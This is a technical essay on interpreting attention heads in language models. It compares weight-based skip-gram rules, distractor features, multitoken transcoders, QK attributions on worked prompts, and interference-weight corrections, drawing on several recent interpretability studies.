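The test was to predict whether a target is active at one position in a 64-token text. The researchers sampled 100 targets from each head, 14,400 in total. A rule matches if its query feature is active at that position, its key feature is active there or earlier, and both of its scores are positive. The prediction is "active" if at least one of the target's rules matches. Half of the texts were the ones that most strongly activate the target, and the other half were random texts where it is inactive.

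Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Scores generally improved with more rules. Gradient-ranked pairs reached higher recall with fewer rules than weight-ranked pairs, but their precision was lower. Features in later layers tended to have lower F1 scores and need more rules. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features well.

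The test is fairly easy, though. Always predicting "active" would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A rule that never predicts an activation gets a precision of 1 by definition. Random texts also rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature. Few have a "then" at the chosen position, so a rule that checked only for "then" might do almost as well as one that also required "If". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation favours recall over precision.

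Many of the hundred rules for one feature can be variants of a single idea. For example, the top keys for a feature that fires in texts about cars include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and "sober" is the best query for all three.

Other rules look like noise. For the "If ... then" feature, the second key is "Both", and its best queries are "én" and two features labelled "pos69" and "pos81". These labels presumably refer to positions 69 and 81, which don't exist in a 64-token text. A ranking based only on weights cannot exclude such pairs.

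Requiring a positive attention score doesn't help much either, because a key's score can be positive and still be the lowest in the text.

### What a distractor hides

The web-address feature shows how an absence rule works. These are the scores of the useful key and the distractor:

| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

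For a query at "com", "twitter" is a better match than "://", but it contributes almost nothing to the target. It suppresses the target mainly by taking attention away from "://", and its negative value score has little effect. Suppose "://" normally gets 60% of the attention and the other tokens contribute nothing. If the content of "://" counts as 1, the target's reading is 0.6. Now add "twitter" and give it as much attention as "://", so that each gets 37.5%. In proportion to the value scores, the content of "twitter" counts as about −0.06. The reading falls to 0.35, which would switch off a target that needs 0.4. Of the drop of 0.25, only 0.02 comes from what the head copies from "twitter", and the rest comes from the attention that "://" has lost.

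A token list would almost certainly miss this. Taking the target's embedding profile back through the head should put "://" near the top, but "twitter" would be close to zero, along with thousands of irrelevant tokens. The texts that activate the feature most strongly don't help either, because they are web addresses without "twitter". Most other sites are also missing from those texts, so a reader would have no reason to notice the absence of this one.

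Attribution with a fixed attention pattern has the same problem. When the feature is active, the text usually doesn't contain "twitter", so there is nothing to attribute to it. When "twitter" is present, its direct contribution is a tiny negative number. The attention score alone would show that "com" attends to "twitter", but not that this suppresses anything. The rule is visible only when both scores are considered together.

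Finding distractors on a particular prompt still takes work. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) computed QK attributions, including negative ones, at every position for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to look for them by hand.

### How common distractors are

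Friedman and colleagues give three figures for how common distractors are. In the abstract, they report absence rules in over a fourth of first-layer features. In the introduction, they say that over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor, a figure that also seems to be for the first layer. In the results section, they say that a majority of skip-gram features have one, but they don't name a layer.

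The layer-by-layer results in the appendix explain the majority figure. The share of features with a distractor grows with depth, so most features overall can have one even if most first-layer features don't. The difference between a fourth and a third remains unexplained, though the larger figure may count only features with a skip-gram rule. The definitions also differ slightly. The main text starts from the key with the highest value score and then finds its best query, while the appendix starts from the query-key pair with the largest product of the two scores.

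All these figures are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. A target counts as having a distractor if any of the 24,576 input features has both a higher attention score with the query than the useful key does and a value score even slightly below zero. If five features have higher attention scores than the useful key, and each independently has a 50% chance of a negative value score, there is a 97% chance that at least one is negative. A high share of targets with distractors could therefore just mean that the useful key rarely has the highest attention score with the query.

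The definition can also miss real distractors. A feature with a small positive value score doesn't count as one, even though it takes attention from the useful key just as effectively as "twitter" does.

The evidence from text is more informative. The distractor appeared in 5% to 25% of the examples that contained a target's key and query features, and the target was less active on average in those examples. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also took the token that most strongly activates each distractor and added one to four copies of it to the start of texts that contained the key and the query. The target's average activation fell further as they added more copies.

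This is good evidence that distractors can suppress features. A comparison with neutral words would make it stronger, because any added word takes some attention and shifts the rest of the text to later positions, which GPT-2 represents explicitly.

### When one feature attracts attention and another is copied

Friedman and colleagues assume that a head copies the features that attract its attention. Their search depends on this assumption because it keeps only the 100 keys with the highest value scores, so a feature that strongly attracts attention but contributes nothing to the target will never appear in a rule.

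The paper gives a counterexample to its own search method. Suppose an output feature fires when the previous token is an adjective. Position features would make the head attend to the previous token, and the head would then copy the information that this token is an adjective. The search would start from adjective features and look for queries that match them, although adjectives don't affect where this head attends. The resulting rules might capture that an adjective matters but would miss that it has to come directly before the current token.

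A complete rule here would name a query-side feature, a key-side feature and a moved feature. The strength of such a rule would depend on the product

$$\underbrace{s_{ik}}_{\text{QK interaction}} \times \underbrace{e^\top W_{OV}\, d_m}_{\text{OV interaction}} ,$$

where $i$ is the query-side feature, $k$ the key-side feature and $m$ the moved feature. With 24,576 features for each role, a target has about 15 trillion possible combinations. An analyst wouldn't have to calculate them all, because the two factors can be ranked separately. The harder problem is that the key-side and moved features have to be active at the same position. How often this happens depends on the text, and a head's weights don't show it.

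Larger models seem to separate where a head looks from what it copies. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, features for a correct answer attract attention to the right option, and the heads then supply its letter, such as "B". If the search used only "B" features as keys, the resulting rule would leave out how the model chose between the options.

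The roles can also partly overlap. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa, a replacement for whole attention layers. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa has about 6,000 small heads per layer instead of 12, with at most 64 active on each token. Each small head resembles an SAE feature because it writes in a single direction, but Lorsa also learns its own query and key weights.

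One of these heads predicts "you" when an earlier phrase with "you" seems to be repeating. If the current word is "thank", the head attends to an earlier "you" that followed "thank". It copies features for "you", which also help attract its attention. Features for "the previous token is thank" attract attention too, and these identify the right "you". A skip-gram rule with "you" as the key and "thank" as the query would leave out the condition that the earlier "you" followed "thank".

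Several pairs of features can also affect the same attention score in opposite directions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that features for "If" and "then" might raise the score, while features for their positions lower it when the two words are far apart. The head's attention then depends on the balance between the two pairs, which a rule with one feature on each side can't express.

### Multitoken transcoders

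Instead of combining the two kinds of interaction afterwards, one can train features that include both from the start. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic in 2025, did this with multitoken transcoders. A multitoken transcoder reads the residual stream at every position, moves each feature's activation between positions and predicts the attention layer's output:

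$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{u \le t} \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{i,h}\, a^{(h)}_{t,u} \Big)\, z_{u,i} .$$

The attention patterns $a^{(h)}$ come from the original model. The encoder determines what moves, and the learned weights $\lambda_{i,h}$, called head loadings, determine how it moves by setting how much feature $i$ uses each head's pattern. A feature can also stay at its position, which lets the transcoder represent MLP-like steps if it has to predict the entire stream after the layer.

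Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clear attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and several had nearly identical head loadings.

The researchers wanted to know whether what a head moves is coupled with where it moves it, so that one should learn the two together. If ordinary SAE features were already the right units, learning them jointly should bring no benefit. They made two comparisons:

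1. They took ordinary SAE features and, in each text, moved them through whichever single head moved them most. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, but not by much. Jermyn and colleagues call this weak evidence for coupling.
2. They trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations, as in an SAE. In alternating steps, they trained a separate decoder to move that encoder's features through one head each. They compared the result with a transcoder that was also limited to one head per feature but could learn its own encoder. The features from the SAE encoder were much harder to interpret. They gave somewhat lower error when very few features were active and comparable or substantially higher error otherwise.

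Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two are probably coupled, although they weren't sure how best to make the comparison. The second result could also arise because an encoder trained to predict what attention does can ignore everything in the stream that no head moves, while an SAE encoder has to represent all of it. The first encoder would have this advantage even if what moves had no particular link to which head moves it.

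Even if coupling is real, it doesn't support Friedman and colleagues' assumption. A transcoder feature could read adjectives and use the attention pattern of a head that attends to the previous token. The feature would then combine what information moves with where it moves, even though the adjective did nothing to attract the head's attention.

Transcoders that limited each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as transcoders that could combine heads, and more of their features attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. He and colleagues similarly found that about 25% of Lorsa's heads correspond to computation spread across several of the original heads. With a separate SAE for each head, as in Friedman and colleagues' study, such computation could appear as several partial features, each with its own list of rules.

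Because multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the model, they can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues call this the biggest remaining question. They tried to answer it by training pairs of query and key features whose scores add up to reproduce a head's pattern. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature in its pair. When each feature was a single direction, they couldn't match the patterns closely with reasonably few active features.

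About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect in these experiments, and adding more features didn't help. Many of them were easy to interpret. For example, some matched surnames, and others matched syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single directions are too restrictive, though they can't rule out a problem with the training.

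Results from He and colleagues suggest the same thing. Lorsa performed much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, even though each of its heads wrote in only one direction. If the conditions that guide attention need many directions, a single pair of query and key features will often describe only part of why a head attends where it does, even when it correctly describes what the head copies.

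## From weights to a particular prompt

A pair's QK attribution is its QK interaction multiplied by the two features' activations on a prompt, $z_{t,i}\, z_{u,j}\, s_{ij}$. This product is the pair's contribution to the attention score on that prompt.

Kamath and colleagues calculate this for every pair of active features at two positions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They include terms for biases and reconstruction error, so that all the terms add up to the head's attention score, and then sort them by size. If the model normalises the stream before the head reads it, they replace the normalisation with a linear approximation for that prompt. This gives the terms a realistic scale, which the scores in Liu and Deng's simulated heads lack.

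These attributions explain one score on one prompt, so generalising from them is risky. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) gives an example from the same model. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and an early head attends from the second piece to the first. The QK attributions pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown this limit.

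### Head loadings

Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions because earlier attribution graphs did not explain attention patterns. An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its edges measure how much one feature contributes to another. The earlier graphs held attention patterns fixed and summed the contributions of all heads, so an edge between features at different tokens showed that information had moved, but not which heads had moved it or why they attended there.

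A head loading is the part of an edge that passes through one head. For a source feature $i$ at position $u$ and a target feature $j$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$z_{u,i}\; z_{t,j}\; a^{(h)}_{t,u}\; d_j^\top W_{OV}^{(h)}\, d_i .$$

This resembles an OV interaction multiplied by attention and activation, except that it uses the target's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues treat the encoder only as a way to find how active each feature is. The head loadings in Jermyn and colleagues' multitoken transcoders are a different quantity, because training fixes them for each feature, regardless of the text.

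There are far too many paths through several heads to calculate a loading for each, so Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in sequence. But some edges now pass through an MLP, which isn't linear. They estimate these edges from gradients, and the estimates may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. They also tried multitoken transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, but reconstruction errors built up across layers and dominated the graphs.

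An analyst can now start from an output, follow its edges back to an earlier token, use the loadings to find the heads responsible, and read those heads' QK attributions.

### Copying "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output. That edge shows only that the model copied the name from there.

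The new method shows two steps. First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. Their scores come mostly from query-side features for first names and key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads move information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. Second, later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". They search both for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

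To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between these two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the name-of-aunt features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in those heads. The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead.

This is strong evidence for a key-side role, because the heads could still copy everything at "Sally" if they attended to it. The researchers had to change many heads, and they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, changing fewer than half as many produced the same effect.

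Several pairs of features can contribute to one score. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after Mary" features on the key side. Separately, name-of-aunt features on both sides interact. The cross terms between these two groups are weak, so a single pair of directions can't describe the head's behaviour even on this one prompt.

Induction can also match on properties other than a word's identity. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The query-side feature responds to an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key-side feature to a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the head copies the line break, which leads to the prediction of another line break. It differs from ordinary induction only in the matching, which happens entirely in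 the queries and keys.

### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

The model completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for *The opposite of "small" is "*) with "grand". Features for "small" contribute to features for "large" through a limited set of heads. The QK attributions for these heads include "opposite" features on the query side and adjective features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, "grand" became much less likely, and the model instead predicted "petit" or words close to it, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

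In this experiment, the researchers steered the "opposite" features to negative values. SAE features never have negative activations in ordinary use, so the results at those strengths are better evidence of what the features can do to the output than of how much they normally contribute.

In the multiple-choice example, the model is asked when World War II ended, given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". Key-side "correct answer" features are active on the 1945 option and attract attention from the end of the prompt. Some of this attraction comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Query-side features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen the attraction.

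Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In some runs, they also added those features to the tokens of A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism, but they could not explain how the features become active on the right option, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

The mechanism may not extend to all multiple-choice questions. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that a feature marking the end of the correct option would not work in every case, and that models seem to use a similar mechanism whether or not such a feature could work. For example, if the question comes after the options, the model can't determine which option is correct while processing them, and a transformer can't later change the activations at those positions. This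 objection is compatible with the result for the World War II prompt, but it counts against treating that result as a general account of how models answer such questions.

### Heads for matches and mismatches

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt has red instead. Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but found no clear evidence of this.

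They traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from the token "banana", much of it from generic features for nouns. The clearer difference between the two prompts is in which heads carry these inputs. One set, the concordance heads, carries them when the colour is yellow, and another set, the discordance heads, when it is red. The inputs themselves also differ somewhat, but not in a way that explains the two answers.

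The QK attributions explain the choice of heads. A query-side "yellow" feature and a key-side "banana" feature raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses both effects.

The signs alone would be weak evidence, because adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change the softmax output. So the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query input to these heads on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of just one such head also flipped the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because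 several properties have to match for the model to answer "Yes".

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A query-side feature for numbers at intervals of 5 interacts with the "5" or "6" at the earlier position, and the interactions have the expected signs.

### What the token profiles would suggest

In their prose, Kamath and colleagues describe these features by their meaning and don't report their token profiles, so the third column of the table is an inference from those descriptions.

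| Prompt | Decisive feature | Likely token profile (inferred) | Role in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Sally | Name of an aunt or uncle | First names, or words that often follow a name | Key-side: attracts attention to "Sally" |
| Opposite of "petit" | Opposite | "opposite", "contrary", "reverse" | Query-side: directs heads that turn "small" into "large" |
| Multiple choice | Correct answer | "correct", "right", or no clear group | Key-side: attracts attention to the right option |
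| Colour of a banana | Yellow, red | Colour words | Query-side: determine which heads attend to "banana" |

If these guesses are right, the profiles would be readable and give a fair idea of when each feature is active, but they would be much worse at predicting the effect of removing one. Without the name-of-aunt features, the model still predicted names of aunts but stopped choosing the one in the text, whereas a list of first names would suggest that removing these features makes names less likely. The "correct answer" feature supports A, B or C depending on where it is active, so no fixed list of letters could describe its effect.

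Kamath and colleagues call these few worked examples their first attempts at applying the method. The examples show that attention roles of this kind exist in a production model, but not how common those roles are.

### Why large weights may never matter

Prompts can also correct the opposite error, where the weights suggest a connection that the model never uses. The most obvious cause is that the two features never occur together, so their attribution is zero in every text, however large their interaction.

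Such weights arise because a model packs more features into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that this forces the weights between features to overlap too, and they call the unwanted connections interference weights. Their simplest example is a network that has to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then reproduce them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but 20 dimensions can't keep 100 features apart, so features also connect to one another.

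To separate useful weights from interference, Olah and colleagues removed each weight and measured how the network's loss changed. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The note is informal, and they ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

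*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for the same thing in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. When the model is written out as separate connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, it has about 331 million weights, including the QK interactions of its four heads.

The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are vocabulary tokens rather than SAE or transcoder features, so poor features can't be the cause.

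The researchers gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, while removing weights by size raised it far more.

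The QK interactions had smaller effects than the weights that lead directly to the output, but showed the same general pattern. This matters for ranking feature pairs by score, because a head's queries and keys have even fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

Large weights aren't always misleading, though. The largest output weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and they were on the punctuation and byte tokens one would expect. Removing interference also doesn't leave a simple model, since 47.6% of all weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that better units of analysis would probably help more than a better filter.

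### Correcting weights with data

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already tried a correction on transcoder features that takes less computation. They begin with the "virtual weight" $V_{ij}$ between an earlier feature $i$ and a later feature $j$. For an ordinary transcoder, this would be $d_i \cdot e_j$, the same product that WeightLens uses. Their transcoders write to several layers, so they add up everything feature $i$ writes before feature $j$'s layer.

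For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the two features are together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\; V_{ij} .$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source feature's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. After this correction, the game feature's strongest connections made more sense. Another feature for game names and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out.

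An example shows how much the correction can change. Suppose a target feature always has the same strength when it is active, and three earlier features connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation while the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

A has by far the largest weight, but its TWERA is zero because it is never active with the target. C ranks first despite its tiny weight. In a different corpus, B might have an average activation of 0.9 while the target is active. Its TWERA would then be 1.8, and it would rank above C without any change to the model.

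This dependence on the dataset is the correction's main drawback. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the method does more than remove interference. The correction also handles inhibition poorly. If a source feature reliably switches the target off, the two are never active together, and this important connection gets a score of zero.

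TWERA doesn't cover attention either, since it includes only connections within one position. A version for QK interactions has to average over pairs of positions and account for what else the head could attend to. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score does this for their small model, but they say it would not scale easily to frontier models.

### What a list of attributions can hide

A pair with a small QK interaction can rank high in a prompt's list of attributions if both its features are very active. Reading only the top of the list can still mislead, because many small terms can outweigh a few large ones. If 2,500 pairs each contribute 0.002, together they add 5 to the score, though none of them stands out.

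Bias terms matter too, as in the multiple-choice example. In "Aunt Mary Sue", the query-side bias makes the heads attend more to names in general. Reconstruction error is harder to deal with, because a large error term shows that something contributed to the score but not what it was.

Even a complete account of one score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because the other positions' scores matter just as much. Turner and colleagues derive how attention changes when someone removes a contribution $c$ from the score of one position. If that position has attention weight $A$, the new weight is

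$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{-c}}{1 - A\,(1 - e^{-c})} .$$

With $c = 1$, a weight of 50% falls to 27%, but a weight of 98% falls only to 95%, and a weight of 2% falls to 0.7%. The same attribution can therefore account for a large change in attention or almost none.

A head can also use this competition to set priorities. Luger and colleagues describe a rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which a head can carry out by giving A a higher score than B. In a text without A, the attributions would explain B's score but wouldn't show that A would have taken the attention away. Like the distractor in web addresses, A has its main effect in texts other than the one being analysed. Luger and colleagues have so far studied only one query and one key at a time, and they say this approach would miss such rules.

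### Rules from weights and facts about prompts

Researchers therefore have to choose between claims based on weights, which don't depend on any input, and claims about a particular prompt. Using the weights, Liu and Deng could score every feature in a dictionary without running the model, and such a search can find an interaction that no available text uses. An attribution describes something that contributed to an actual score, but it requires a prompt and may differ on another one. Olah and colleagues write that Anthropic designed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. They also think that the most ambitious goals of interpretability require an analysis of the whole model, which prompts alone can't provide.

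A weight-based table also depends on data, though indirectly, because its features come from an SAE trained on a corpus. Neither weight-based nor prompt-specific numbers are enough on their own to establish that changing a feature would change the output.

It is also unclear whether researchers should always discard interactions between features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An attacker might be able to simultaneously activate two features that never occur together in ordinary text. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably mostly ignore interference weights, but say they aren't fully convinced.

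Another reason for caution is that a head can do similar things in different settings using different features. Luger and colleagues found that a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions does similar things elsewhere, such as in sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogues. In each case, a query-side feature for content the model is about to produce interacts with a key-side feature that marks the relevant content. But the active features differ between settings, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature.

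Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features with similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in a wider range of contexts. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head gives them similar keys. A correction based on co-occurrence would score the cross-pairs at zero, although they are some of the best evidence that the head follows one general rule. The researchers call this their best guess and note that they checked only a handful of examples.

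### Checking candidates from weights

The lists in *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, the informal analysis of layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B, contain the kind of pairs that need checking against a running model. The experiments on Claude suggest a way to do it:

1. Rank the pairs for each query-side feature by their weights, at a distance that the head actually uses.
2. Search varied text for places where the query-side feature is active and the key-side feature is active earlier. If there are none, write prompts that should activate both.
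3. Compute the pair's attribution at every position the head could attend to, and see whether it favours the expected one.
4. Remove one of the features from the head's attention calculation only, and measure the change in attention. For comparison, remove another feature with a similar activation.
5. Let the rest of the model respond and measure the output. Repeat this with the other heads' attention fixed, to see whether they were compensating.

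A pair that fails the second step may still matter in rare texts. A pair that passes the first three but fails the fourth probably contributes to a score that other terms or positions outweigh.

Luger and colleagues' study of an attention head for places shows how weights, prompts and interventions can support one another. They noticed that the head sometimes attends to the odd one out, so they wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

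The head's queries and keys explain this result. After the averages are subtracted, a country's query has a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive cosine of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. But many real texts that activate the head don't fit this pattern neatly, and Luger and colleagues regard the pattern as only part of what the head does.

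One text looked like an exception to the rule. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The largest QK attribution paired a query-side feature for Ivory Coast with a key-side feature for Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This supports the rule, although the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about the original text also raised the score.

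Luger and colleagues still had to explain why a Zambian feature was active on "a". They found that an earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote the Zambian features at "a". Those features then caused a later head to attend to "a".

Other researchers can now try this kind of analysis on open models. Luger and colleagues published the interface of their tool, HeadVis, with a demonstration on all the heads of Google's Gemma 3 1B. The release includes instructions for connecting other models, but users have to supply the code that computes those models' QK and OV attributions. The release also leaves out two functions that the study of the place head relied on: typing in new sentences and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens.
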